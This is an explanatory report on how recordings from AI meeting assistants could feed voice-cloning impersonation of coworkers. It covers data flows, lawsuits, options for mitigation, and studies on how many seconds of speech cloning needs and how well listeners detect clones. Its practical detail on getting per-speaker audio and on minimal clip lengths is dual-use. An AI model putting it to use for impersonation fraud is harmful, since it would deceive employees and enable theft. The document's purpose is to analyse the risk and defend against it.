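# Recorded Meetings and AI Meeting Assistants as Material for Impersonating Colleagues

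## What a meeting assistant records and stores

A meeting assistant, also called an AI notetaker, is software that records or transcribes a meeting and writes notes from it. Familiar examples include Otter.ai, Fireflies, Zoom AI Companion and Microsoft Copilot. The assistant produces a meeting archive, which contains the audio, often the video, a transcript, a summary, profiles of the speakers, and details such as the title, time and guest list. *AI Meeting Assistants*, a post by Thomas and Pregasen (2026) on the blog of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how talk that was once "oral and ephemeral" becomes a permanent, searchable record.

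That record is useful to the people who made it, and it may also be useful to an impostor. Impersonating a colleague means pretending, to someone at work, to be a person they know, usually to get money, a password or a document. Voice cloning is generating new speech that sounds like a particular person, using software that works from a sample of their real speech, called the reference clip. Vishing is phishing by voice, on the telephone or in a call application, with or without a cloned voice. A pretext is the story an impostor tells to make the request seem normal, such as that the supplier has changed banks and the invoice from Tuesday's meeting has to be paid today.

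A meeting archive could help an impersonator with the voice, the story, or both, depending on what the assistant captured and in what form, which varies a good deal between assistants.

### Three kinds of assistant

The most visible kind of meeting assistant is a bot that joins the call as an extra participant, with its own tile and a name that usually identifies it as a notetaker. It records whatever a human guest would hear. Even so, *AI Notetakers* (2026), a note on the legal risks by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that in a growning number of cases people realise a bot was present only when its summary arrives in their inbox.

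Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet also have built-in recording and transcription, so a meeting assistant can be part of the platform and not appear as an extra guest. Zoom also streams live meetings to other companies' applications. *How can a public Google Meet add-on access real-time participant audio*, a developer's post on a Google forum, describes a product that uses a visible recording bot on Google Meet, Microsoft's own bot architecture on Teams, and a live stream on Zoom that adds no participant. The guest list therefore doesn't reliably show whether an outside company is receiving the conversation.

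The remaining kind runs on one participant's side, as an application on a laptop or phone or as a separate device, and never joins the call. Zoom and Google Meet tell participants when the platform is recording, but those notices don't cover this kind of assistant, and neither do any limits the platform or host sets on recording. Other participants have to rely on the person using it to tell them. As Thorin Klosowski, a privacy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), "You hope the other person would tell you that they're doing that."

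### One meeting, from microphone to archive

Take a half-hour budget call on Zoom between three employees and a supplier's account manager, with an outside assistant connected to Zoom's live stream.

According to Zoom's developer guide, *Handling media data*, an application can receive meeting audio as a separate stream for each participant or as one merged stream. By default, the server sends a packet of audio every 20 milliseconds, and each packet includes the speaker's identifier, display name and the time. While the application is connecting, the server holds up to 60 seconds of audio and then delivers it, so the start of the conversation is not lost. If a participant mutes their microphone, the server stops sending their audio. The application can also receive video, the shared screen and chat messages sent to everyone, but not private messages.

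Speech recognition then turns the audio into text and timestamps each utterance. The assistant can do this itself or take a transcript from Zoom that already includes the speaker's name, the start and end times, and the language.

The software then works out who spoke when, a step called diarization. With a single mixed recording, it typically cuts the audio into short pieces, computes a voiceprint for each (a set of numbers derived from speech and used to recognise a voice), and groups the pieces whose voiceprints are close. It labels the groups "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and makes mistakes where people talk over one another. When each participant has a separate stream, the software has almost nothing to work out, because each stream belongs to one connection. The exception is a conference room, where several people share a microphone and therefore a stream.

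To replace a label such as "Speaker 2" with a name, the assistant may use the meeting account, the calendar invitation, or a name that a user types in. It may also compare the voice with a stored profile. In a Microsoft Teams meeting room, for example, the transcript names speakers who have enrolled a voice profile and labels the others as guests.

A language model then condenses the transcript into a summary with decisions and a list of tasks. The meeting data is usually stored in more than one place. In *What CIOs need to know about AI notetaking security*, Klein and Spadafino (2026) advise CIOs to check the platform's own cloud, connected services from other companies, and individual users' accounts. They write that many organisations find that recording and transcription were on by default and that nobody had considered the consequences. According to Thomas and Pregasen, the content in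 most deployments passes through the servers of the assistant's vendor, which may keep it. Copies also reach users' computers. Grand Valley State University's *Recording to the Cloud in Zoom*, a help page for staff and students, explains that a cloud recording includes video, audio and chat text, and that users can stream or download the files.

Sharing is often automatic and easy to misjudge, so meeting material can reach people outside the conversation without anyone breaking into a system. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a case in the United States in which a notetaker recorded allegedly discriminatory remarks made after one participant had left, and then circulated them. In the budget call, the same thing would email the supplier whatever the three employees said about her after she hung up.

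### What remains afterwards

After the call four different things may sit in the archive, and people discussing the risk often run them together.

The recording contains the meeting's audio and sometimes video. Anyone who has it can hear a person's pace, accent and habitual phrases, and can use an excerpt as a reference clip for voice cloning. Cloning systems need only a short sample, so a single meeting is usually long enough.

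A voiceprint lets its holder recognise a voice, either to decide whether the same person speaks in two recordings or to check whether a caller matches a profile on file. It contains no playable speech. ABC News reports that voiceprints can be used to reach restricted information, including the contents of bank accounts. That is true of the technology, but a stolen voiceprint alone would not get a thief past a bank's voice check. The bank computes a fresh voiceprint from the live call and compares it with the stored one, so the thief would still need speech that matches. Cloning normally starts from audio. Some speech generators do work from a set of numbers that represents the speaker, but they compute those numbers from a reference clip, and numbers from an unrelated recognition system cannot simply be used in their place.

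Teams can store a voice profile with or without the audio used to make it. Users can opt in to a profile, which Microsoft uses to recognise speakers and cut out background voices. Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment* describes two ways of making one. A user who enrols manually, from the settings page, leaves an audio recording that the user can later export. A user who chooses express enrolment lets Teams build the profile from ordinary speech in a couple of meetings, and Microsoft keeps no audio recording. Administrators cannot export the data from either method. When Microsoft (2025) announced express enrolment, it said the feature would be on by default for enterprise customers, though each user still has to accept a prompt. It later moved the rollout to June 2026. Data from manual enrolment would be more useful to someone trying to copy a voice because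 it includes a recording, although both kinds of profile are designed to identify the speaker equally well. If the company also records its meetings, audio of the user's voice exists whichever method they choose.

The transcript contains the meeting's words but not the speakers' voices. Someone who has it learns which invoice is late, who approves payments, what the team calls its projects and how one colleague usually addresses another. An impersonator can use these details to build a pretext, which works just as well in an email as on the telephone.

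The meeting details are the simplest of the four, consisting of names, email addresses, titles, times and the calendar entry. Someone who has them can work out roughly who works with whom, and when a given manager is likely to be in another meeting and unable to answer the phone. These details can remain after the rest is gone. Deleting the audio removes the reference clip but not the meeting details, and removing the names from a transcript leaves the audio unchanged. A rule that protects "meeting data" in general may therefore protect against one use and do little about another.

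### One file for everybody or one for each speaker

Meeting recordings come in two forms, and the difference matters to anyone interested in a single voice. Microsoft defines them for developers as mixed audio, which combines all participants in one stream, and unmixed audio, which has a separate channel for each participant.

Zoom lets an ordinary host save the second form, a separate audio file for each participant. A post on its developer forum, *How recording a separate audio file affects file size*, describes the account setting for this. According to a reply in another thread there, *Are meeting recordings done in single channel or multiple channels*, the setting works for both cloud recordings and those saved on the host's computer. In May 2025 a Zoom employee pointed a customer to it in *No separate audio files*. Each file lasts as long as the whole meeting, so if someone says only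 "goodbye" at the end of a half-hour meeting, the rest of their file is silent. According to the file-size post, Zoom's transcription works the same way whether or not the setting is on, because Zoom already has the separate streams and the setting only controls whether they are saved.

Microsoft and Google let applications receive participants' voices separately, within limits. According to Microsoft's *Class AudioMediaBuffer*, a reference page for Teams bot developers, a bot can receive up to four unmixed streams at a time. Verint, which sells recording systems to companies, uses this feature. Its Teams recorder receives a list of participants and, with the option on, each person's voice as a separate stream. Google's *Manage virtual media streams in Meet Media API* describes three streams, which carry the voices of the three loudest people. Each voice can be matched to a participant by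 an identifier that stays constant until that person leaves. In August 2025 that interface was still a preview, and Google required every participant in the call to be enrolled in the preview programme.

A limit of three or four streams at any one moment is a weak safeguard. People in meetings mostly take turns, so over half an hour everyone in a larger group will pass through the available streams.

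Makers of meeting assistants can also get separate audio for each participant from outside suppliers. One supplier, Recall.ai, sells meeting bots to other software makers. Its *How to get Separate Audio per Participant (Async)* lists separate audio files for Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Webex, with Slack Huddles and GoTo Meeting in beta. Its *How to get Separate Audio per Participant (Realtime)* describes live audio in which each piece comes with the participant's name, host status and, where available, email address.

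These labels distinguish separate speaker files from a mixed recording. Someone who steals a mixed recording of the budget call has to find the finance manager's voice, know that it is hers, and exclude the moments when others talk over her. A patient person with one target can do this without much difficulty, and diarization software automates much of it, so the separate file saves a modest amount of work in a single planned fraud. It saves much more for a thief with ten thousand meetings, because the archive is already sorted by person and tied to an address. However, the labels do not prove identity, since a display name is whatever the user typed and a shared room microphone puts several people under one name.

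### Who ends up in the archive

Good figures on the use of meeting assistants are scarcer than figures on AI at work in general. The polling organisation Gallup uses large samples and does not sell assistants. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 and that 47% said their organisation had brought in AI tools, but gives no separate figure for meeting assistants. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, cites a Gallup survey for its figure of 12% using meeting assistants or transcription tools.

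That 12% is almost certainly a share of AI users, not of all workers. The same chart shows 61% using chatbots, which is more than the share of workers who used AI at all in the third quarter of 2025. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* puts that share at 45%, from a survey of 23,068 employed adults. Taking 12% of either Gallup total gives roughly 5 or 6 workers in every hundred. Software Finder, a software comparison site, got 19% in a survey of 1,000 full-time professionals. Professionals spend more time in meetings than the workforce as a whole, and the site has some interest in these tools being popular, so the lower estimate is safer for workers in general.

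Being recorded by a meeting assistant is far more common than using one. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 8, 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, in which 33.4% said that an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings and another 22.4% could not say whether they had been recorded. The margin of error is about 4.4 points. Kolmogorov Law, the law firm that commissioned the survey, sells no notetaker but has its own reasons to draw attention to recording without consent. The gap between use and being recorded is still about what one would expect, since one person's assistant records everyone on the call.

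People are not always asked for permission before an AI notetaker records them. Of the 167 respondents who had encountered a notetaker, KEYT reports, 34.7% said that someone always asked first. A quarter were never asked and saw the bot appear, and 3.6% found out only afterwards. The margin of error for this smaller group is about 7.6 points, so the true share of people who are always asked could be as high as about 42%.

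People who never signed up for an assistant can therefore have their voices in its archive, and one of them has sued. Werman and Frawley (2025) allege in the *Class Action Complaint* they filed for Katelin Cruz that Fireflies recorded her in a virtual meeting on November 18, 2025, after a participant switched the assistant on through the account of the host organisation, Western Illinois Dreamers. They allege that Cruz had no Fireflies account and had never agreed to its terms, and that the company took her voiceprint without the written consent that Illinois law requires. They put the company's reach at more than 500,000 organisations and 20 million individuals. These are allegations, not court findings.

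The weakest step in Werman and Frawley's argument is the claim that telling speakers apart "necessarily involves" making a template of each voice. If the meeting platform gives the assistant a separate, named stream for each participant, the assistant can attribute every sentence correctly without computing a voiceprint. Their inference is much stronger when a user uploads a mixed audio file. Whether Fireflies holds a voiceprint of Cruz depends on how it processed that meeting, which outsiders cannot tell from the transcript. The claim that Fireflies recorded Cruz is less doubtful, and the recording is what matters for cloning.

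## Three views on who should reduce the risk

Cruz had no Fireflies account, so she could not change a setting to keep her voice out of the archive. Someone else would have had to act for her: the vendor that stores the recording, the customer that switched on the assistant, or the organisation that later takes a call from someone impersonating her. Each option has advocates, but they seldom debate one another. Privacy lawyers and regulators write mainly about consent, corporate lawyers about litigation, and security practitioners about fraudulent calls. Few of them discuss cloned colleagues and meeting archives together, so some of their arguments fit this problem better than others.

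### Limit the material at its source

The argument for putting the duty on vendors starts with meeting participants who never agreed to a vendor's terms. Werman and Frawley point out that Fireflies' terms of service apply only to people who register, click to agree or otherwise use the service. Under those terms, users consent to Fireflies storing recordings of the Fireflies meetings they join. With some assistants, participants may not know that one is in use. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a plaintiff suing Granola, whose notetaker does not join calls as a visible bot, cites the company's advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

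Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a senior researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, doubts that one participant can agree for the rest. Otter.ai makes the account holder responsible for getting everyone else's permission. In Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026), she argues that this would probably fail under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because consent must be informed, specific and freely given. She adds that employees' consent is doubtful in any case because their employer has power over them. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has also rejected the idea that people consent simply by joining a session after being warned that joining counts as consent. According to its *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, consent to one recording ends with that session.

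Consent and fraud are separate problems, since a thief can steal a recording that everyone agreed to, but both involve control over the recording. A person without an account can't shorten the retention period (how long a company keeps material before deleting it), restrict downloads or see who has opened the file, so she relies on whoever stores the recording to protect it. She may not know which companies have her voice.

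Advocates of limits add that nobody can change their voice after a leak. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports that plaintiffs suing Google argue that people cannot easily replace or revoke any biometric identifier once it is exposed or misused. A company can reset a stolen password in minutes. Werman and Frawley conclude that people whose voiceprints are stolen face a higher risk of identity theft and fraud. The argument is stronger for audio recordings than for voiceprints, because a voiceprint alone won't unlock an account. Adult voices change slowly, so a recording made this year would probably still work as a reference clip in several years, whereas the overdue invoice in the transcript will be out of date within a month or two.

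The remaining premise is scale. If Fireflies serves as many organisations as Werman and Frawley allege, a single failure there could expose the meetings of many firms at once, and no customer could prevent it by choosing better settings. A careful employer also cannot protect its staff in meetings that other companies record. Mayer Brown notes that outside participants, whom the organisation does not control, may switch recording on. A finance manager who talks to forty suppliers a year might have her voice in a dozen archives that do not belong to her employer.

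Some vendors also use the material for their own purposes. According to *AI voice transcription*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, when a supplier retrains its transcription system on customers' recordings, people commonly listen to the voices and transcribe them by hand. AEPD treats a supplier that retrains for its own purposes as a "controller", the party that decides how to use personal data and is legally responsible for it. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, reports that Granola by default uses anonymised data from its free and business plans to improve its models. Users can turn this off, but the company says it can't guarantee that it didn't use their data before then. Anonymised text would be of little use to an impostor, so the concern about impersonation applies mostly to vendors that keep raw audio.

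Werman and Frawley ask the court to order permanent deletion, and they fault Fireflies for publishing no schedule for destroying voiceprints. The AEPD wants organisations to choose suppliers that collect less data, especially metadata. Neither asks vendors to cap bulk downloads or to stop saving a separate file for each speaker, measures that would extend the argument to impersonation. Ponce Del Castillo wants employers to block consumer notetakers and limit retention in the tools they approve, and the AEPD treats organisations that use a transcription service as controllers too. Ponce Del Castillo and the AEPD accept much of the case against vendors but still give employers a large part of the work.

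### Leave control with the customer

Corporate lawyers tend to assume that companies will use these tools and ask how to do it safely. Clifford Chance writes that the recent lawsuits should not be seen as "a reason to avoid the technology altogether". The firm calls the issues highly context-specific, which is the main argument for customer control. The right treatment of a recording depends on what people said in the meeting, and the customer is far better placed to know that than a vendor setting one rule for everybody. For example, Thomas and Pregasen would pause recording for legal advice, personnel matters, mergers and the response to a security incident, but they would let a company keep a public webinar longer than usual.

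Employers also have duties to keep records. A company facing a lawsuit in the United States has to preserve relevant material, a duty lawyers call a litigation hold. Mayer Brown advises companies to set retention periods that fit such holds, industry rules and state laws on disposing of data. Suppose the supplier from the budget call sues over a promise she says the finance manager made. If the vendor deleted all audio after a fixed number of days, with no way to suspend deletion, the customer could lose evidence it was legally required to keep.

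The AEPD's second post gives another reason to keep audio, at least for a while, although the regulator doesn't draw this conclusion itself. In its example, a transcription system turns the surname "Schindler" into "Hitler". The organisation using the system has to correct such errors without undue delay, and checking what someone said is much easier while the recording exists. Deleting the audio as soon as the transcript is ready would protect the speaker's voice but leave them with less proof of any errors in the transcript.

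Customers can also reduce the risk if the product has the right settings. Thomas and Pregasen recommend a short default retention period with automatic deletion, role-based access, and regular review of the logs of who opened what. Clifford Chance would switch off automatic sharing. A notetaker founder quoted in Briefly's *I built an AI notetaker to capture every meeting* says, "Every meeting should be captured, but not every recording needs to be shared." The same founder wants participants to be able to remove the bot partway through a meeting.

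Vendors stand to gain from this division of labour. AssemblyAI sells speech recognition, and its *Biometric Notice and Consent FAQs* makes customers responsible for giving the notices and getting the consents that biometric laws require. Otter.ai has argued in court that it merely provides a service to meeting participants, but a federal judge declined to accept that position at an early stage of the case.

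A harder problem is that companies with controls may not use them. Chris Pluymers, a Michigan lawyer quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *AI note-takers promise easy meeting recaps, but becomes data someone else holds* (2026), says that most companies using notetakers have none of the systems that Illinois law requires, such as a documented retention schedule and a destruction policy. The contract with the vendor also limits what controls can do. Thomas and Pregasen describe a "gap between ownership and actual control", in which a customer may own its transcript while the vendor has a licence to keep data derived from it. They advise companies to check whether a promise not to train on customer data still applies after the contract ends. A bank with a legal department can negotiate that, but a small charity on a free plan has to accept the standard terms, and its guests' voices go into the same archive.

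Amy Dufrane, the chief executive of HRCI, which trains and certifies human resources staff, takes customer control to its limit. "I don't think companies should use it at all," she told the Associated Press in the story ABC News carried, citing "huge risks to the organization". She still leaves the decision with the employer, but wants it made once, for every meeting. She suggests that staff tell outsiders, "Our company policy is that this meeting cannot be recorded", so that a salesperson who wants to make a good impression doesn't have to object personally.

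Others take similar but less drastic steps. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, told the Associated Press that he won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Meeting Tools Pose Privacy Risks as Offices Boost Technology* (2025) worry that opponents in a lawsuit will demand the transcripts.

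Refusing to record is the strongest measure an employer can take against impersonation, because a thief cannot steal recordings that don't exist. But the company also loses the notes, including ones that would have helped it in a dispute. A ban also applies only to the company's own staff, who may ignore it. Clifford Chance warns of employees who record covertly with devices built into tie-clips, credit cards or smart glasses, and Mayer Brown warns of unapproved tools that the IT department can't see. A ban that staff ignore could be worse than a managed tool, because the recordings would sit in personal accounts with no company retention rule.

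### Treat voices as public and check identity another way

Security practitioners start instead with the person who answers the phone. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, describes a help desk worker who gets a frantic call in the cloned voice of a well-known executive, supposedly locked out of an account. McWalters, who works at Google Cloud, writes that executives with public profiles are "frequently recorded in keynotes, earnings calls, and interviews". In this account, attackers build clones from those recordings and don't need a meeting archive. The evidence comes from Google's threat researchers and from client work by Mandiant, Google's security consulting arm.

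The American standards agency NIST reached a similar conclusion about machines that recognise voices. "Biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets," according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), because people can often obtain them online or otherwise without consent. The agency bars voice comparison as a way of logging in to the systems its guidelines cover. That rule doesn't address a clerk who recognises a colleague on the phone, but the same reasoning applies, since a voice that anyone can copy is poor proof of who is speaking. The same section still requires organisations to secure biometric data as sensitive personal information.

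Some advisers go further and assume that voices are already exposed. ITProSource, a small IT provider, tells businesses that they needn't take down their public videos but "must assume your voice is already cloned". Plaintiffs argue for limits because a voice is permanent, but on this view that permanence weakens the case for limits. If a speaker's keynote is already online, deleting the recording of last week's meeting won't make the voice secret again.

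Supporters of this view also argue that a check that ignores the voice works the same way wherever the clone came from. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) extends the network security principle "never trust, always verify" to what people see and hear. Its main safeguard is the out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a second channel that the requester did not choose, such as a call to a number already on file. An impostor would then have to control both channels at once. JPMorganChase gives much the same advice about unusual requests. McWalters would also replace text-message codes and approval prompts with hardware keys or passkeys tied to a device, and would stop judging help desk workers by how quickly they finish calls that involve someone's identity, because that measure rewards skipping the check.

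McWalters uses figures to argue that the check must come before access, not after. In Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, voice phishing accounted for 23% of cloud-related security incidents. The median time between a successful intrusion and its hand-off to another attacker fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds, which leaves almost no time to notice a mistake and undo it. The 23% covers all voice phishing, so it doesn't show how many callers used a cloned voice. Attempts with clones do occur. OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Attacks Target Major Wall Street Firms* (2026) describes a series of them, with no reported data breach. That result could reflect good checks or unconvincing callers.

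This case is strongest for chief executives and weakens further down the organisation chart. McWalters writes specifically about executives with public personas. Most employees have never given a keynote, and a finance manager's voice may be in many meeting archives but nowhere on the open web. A junior colleague in accounts could find a call from the finance manager more persuasive than one from a chief executive who has never called before. An earnings call is also unlikely to reveal which supplier is waiting for payment. In the Associated Press story, the privacy analyst Klosowski observes that text is much easier to search than video and cheaper to store, which suggests that stolen transcripts could be more convenient for an attacker than stolen recordings.

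### The disputed questions

A company could combine all three approaches by buying from a vendor that stores less data, managing its own settings, and requiring staff to confirm payment requests through another channel. The three views disagree about which measures are worthwhile and whether one of them makes the others unnecessary. This disagreement depends on five questions, most of which evidence could settle.

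1. Does meeting audio improve a clone? If a few seconds from a conference talk work as well as hours of meetings, limits on audio help only people who have no public recordings. The case for limits is much broader if longer or more natural speech makes a clone noticeably more convincing.

2. Do transcripts and meeting details add something that public sources lack? An impostor can learn a good deal from a company website and LinkedIn. If the details that make a request believable are mostly internal, then a voice being public already doesn't make the archive harmless.

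3. Do criminals steal this material and then use it to impersonate people? A breach shows only that the theft is possible. An impostor who has a stolen recording may still find it easier to use something else.

4. Would limits change the outcome? An attacker who can't get the meeting audio might use a voicemail greeting, or send an email and skip the voice altogether. The answer may also differ between a limit that a vendor builds in for everyone and one that each customer has to remember to switch on.

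5. Can identity checks carry the load alone? They would have to hold up when the caller is impatient and senior, and they would have to cover requests that seem too small to be worth checking, such as a colleague asking for a copy of last month's supplier list.

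## How much a meeting recording adds to a voice clone

Whether meeting audio improves a clone depends on how much speech the cloning software can use and on whether people who know the speaker can hear the difference. Researchers have fairly good measurements of how much speech the software can use, but much less evidence about listeners who know the speaker. Those listeners matter more here, because an accounts clerk who answers the phone has usually heard the finance manager many times.

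### How a short clip carries a voice

A few years ago, cloning a voice meant training a model on hours of one person's speech. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, trained a speech model on recordings of Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, and repeated the training with less and less of her speech. About 19 hours gave a voice nearly indistinguishable from hers, and ten hours did almost as well. At five hours the model began to mispronounce words. At two hours about half of the test sentences were obviously artificial, and the one-hour model was unusable. With software like that, meeting archives would have mattered a great deal, because few people outside politics and broadcasting have ten hours of publicly available recordings of their speech.

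Current systems do the slow work of learning to turn text into speech in advance, using thousands of hours of recordings of many people. After that, they need only a reference clip to set the voice. An encoder, a separate small network, can reduce the clip to a list of numbers that describes the voice as a whole, and the speech model then adjusts its output to those numbers. Alternatively, the software can use a compressed form of the clip as a prompt, placing it before the speech to be generated, so that what the model generates next sounds like the same person speaking new words.

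Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, used both methods. They started with a model that already produced video with sound but gave users no control over whose voice spoke. Their encoder produces 1,024 numbers, which one new layer turns into a scale γ and a shift β. The model then replaces each internal audio value h with h(1 + γ) + β. Training starts with γ and β at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The reference clip is placed beside the new audio and stays fixed while the model generates the rest from noise, so the model can use the clip for every part of the new speech. After one round of training on many voices, the model needed only a clip from each new speaker.

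Some suppliers still train on the individual's voice, but with minutes of speech instead of hours. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a Turkish speech system made by their company, PatientDesk AI. Its "instant" clone works from a reference clip. For a "professional" clone, the company trains a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of the person's speech. This training takes about two minutes of computing.

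### Scoring the copy

Researchers usually judge a clone by its speaker similarity. Software computes one voiceprint from real speech and another from the generated speech. If the two voiceprints are the lists of numbers a and b, then

speaker similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the length of each list, so only their directions count. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1. A higher score means the voices are more alike.

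A similarity score means little without knowing which voiceprint software produced it. Mikheev and colleagues scored the same generated speech with three different programs and got averages of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.94, so scores from studies that used different programs are not comparable. With their software, Saygili and colleagues compared recordings of 13 people and found that a threshold of 0.45 rejected 0.5% of genuine matches and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different people. They also warn against reading much into differences smaller than about 0.05.

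### How many seconds are enough

In 2026, three groups published measurements of how a voice clone changes as the reference clip gets longer. In all three sets, the clone stopped improving by the time the clip reached half a minute.

Mikheev and colleagues ran 82 variations of their system on part of a benchmark made from studio recordings of 30 English speakers. The clone's similarity to the speaker rose with the length of the sample clip up to about 4 seconds and hardly changed after that. Similarity fell sharply for clips under 2 seconds, which they suspect are too short for the encoder to describe a voice properly. The early plateau may partly reflect the system's training, which used speech clips of at most 2.5 seconds.

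In *MambaVoiceCloning* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid online listeners rated how closely each clone resembled the real speaker on the usual five-point scale. The average rating was 3.87 for a 2-second clip, 3.94 for 4 seconds, 4.02 for 6 seconds and 4.03 for 8 seconds. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the gain from 2 to 8 seconds is small and the gain from 6 to 8 seconds is negligible. This is partly because the system describes a voice by averaging features over every slice of the clip, and that average probably changes little after six seconds of ordinary speech.

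PatientDesk's system benefited from longer clips, up to about 30 seconds. Saygili and colleagues tested instant clones of four speakers, with three texts and three random variations of each. Similarity rose from 0.56 with a 5-second clip to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. The system broke down with longer clips. When speech recognition software transcribed the output, the character error rate was 47% for 60-second clips and 90% for 120-second clips. The gain up to half a minute is larger than the 0.05 that they treat as noise, but they tested only four speakers, and no panel of listeners checked whether the difference was audible.

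If the finance manager speaks for a quarter of the half-hour budget call described at the beginning of this account, the recording contains seven and a half minutes of her voice. That is fifteen times as much as an instant clone could use in any of these experiments, and more than PatientDesk asks for a professional clone. In the company's tests on four speakers, average similarity was 0.77 for professional clones and 0.65 for instant ones.

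It is less clear whether more speech would help further. For one speaker, the company trained one clone on 580 seconds of speech and another on 78 seconds, and the clone trained on more speech scored lower (0.68 against 0.72). Saygili and colleagues suspect that a match between recording sessions matters more than the amount of speech, but this comparison covers only one speaker, and other advice favors longer recordings. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, report that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs suggests at least 30 minutes of source material, and they collected at least an hour for each of the four newsreaders they cloned. Collecting half an hour of the finance manager's speech would take about four meetings like the budget call.

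Hours of meetings add almost nothing to an instant clone beyond the first half-minute. A clone trained on the individual improves measurably with a few minutes of audio, but only a supplier's suggestion supports using more. A large archive lets the cloner choose the best material, but this seems to matter little when the recordings are decent. PatientDesk's system scored 0.672 with the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording and 0.637 with the first 20 seconds, a difference small enough that its makers caution against reading much into it. Someone who stole ten meetings could probably make about as good a clone as someone who stole two hundred.

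### Noise, echo and laptop microphones

Much of the evidence on clip length comes from studio recordings, whereas people in meetings often speak into laptops in kitchens and shared offices. Recording each participant in a separate audio file keeps out the other speakers on the call, but not the noise and echo in the participant's own room.

In one of their tests, Saygili and colleagues included difficult reference clips, which had echo, music, noise or heavy compression, or were recorded on a laptop microphone. Over 200 runs with clean and difficult clips together, the improved version of their system skipped 1.7% of the words it was supposed to speak. With clean clips alone it skipped 0.18%, so nearly all the remaining errors came from the difficult ones. The figures don't separate the effect of a laptop microphone from that of the other problems.

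Steady background noise did far more damage. When the speech had only about 16 times the power of the noise (a 12-decibel difference), the system skipped 29% to 49% of the words. That would ruin a live call, but it protects a speaker less against a recorded message, because an impersonator can hear that words are missing and discard it.

Poor sound could even help an impostor. Mikheev and colleagues found that several competing systems spoke new text in a clean, studio-like voice that was further from the real speaker, while their own system copied the acoustic quirks of the reference recording along with the voice. Coworkers mostly hear one another through laptop microphones and meeting software, so a clone with that sound might seem more familiar to them than a polished one. None of these experiments tested this.

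### What listeners hear

A clerk who takes a call from a voice clone might notice that it doesn't sound like the finance manager or that it doesn't sound human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether 604 listeners recruited online could detect either problem. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning, using each speaker's answers to only two prompts.

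In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. The median rate of "same" answers was 100% when both clips were real and came from one person, and 83% when one of the two was a clone. It was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything. In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

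*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether listeners hear a clone as the person it copies. Its 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgments on interview and podcast recordings of 100 public figures and on clones made with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system. Listeners heard two real recordings of one person, made on different occasions, as the same speaker in only 69% of judgments. They heard a clone as its source in 59%, which looks far less alarming than the earlier result, and two different people of the same sex, with similar ages and accents, as the same speaker in 26%.

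The clone scored ten points lower than the real speaker. If a stranger with a similar voice scores 26% and the real speaker scores 69%, the clone covered about three-quarters of the gap. The same calculation on the medians from Barrington and colleagues gives about four-fifths, so the two studies' results are closer on this measure than their headline figures are. Real pairs were probably easier in the earlier study because each speaker had recorded every answer with the same web application, whereas the celebrities' recordings came from different programmes.

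The clones were also more uneven than the averages suggest. For about a quarter of the 400 pairs in which Tang and Groh matched a speaker with their own clone, most listeners heard two different people. Similarity scores only partly predict which clones will fool listeners. The best of the eleven speech models they tested explained 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments. Listeners also answered "same" less often for high-scoring clones than the pattern for real recordings predicted. PatientDesk's score of 0.77 for its professional clones may therefore overstate how convincing they would sound.

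People are no better at recognizing that a voice is artificial. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) had 472 people compete against detection software in an online game, over 14,912 rounds. Müller and Choong (2026) repeated the game in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, with 1,768 players and 138 speech generators. Players correctly identified 72.9% of the fakes in the first game and 71.2% in the second, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

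Müller and Choong interpret the drop as growing distrust of real speech. Some of it could instead be due to the real clips in the later game, which came at least partly from newer collections and may have been harder to judge. The players had chosen to play a game about fakes and learned the right answer after each round, so they were probably more alert than someone answering the phone at work. Even so, they identified only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, almost exactly the rate Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs.

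If the drop is real, it is a problem for workplaces as well as for listeners, because a clerk who has become suspicious of voices in general will doubt the real finance manager more often without catching the clone any more often.

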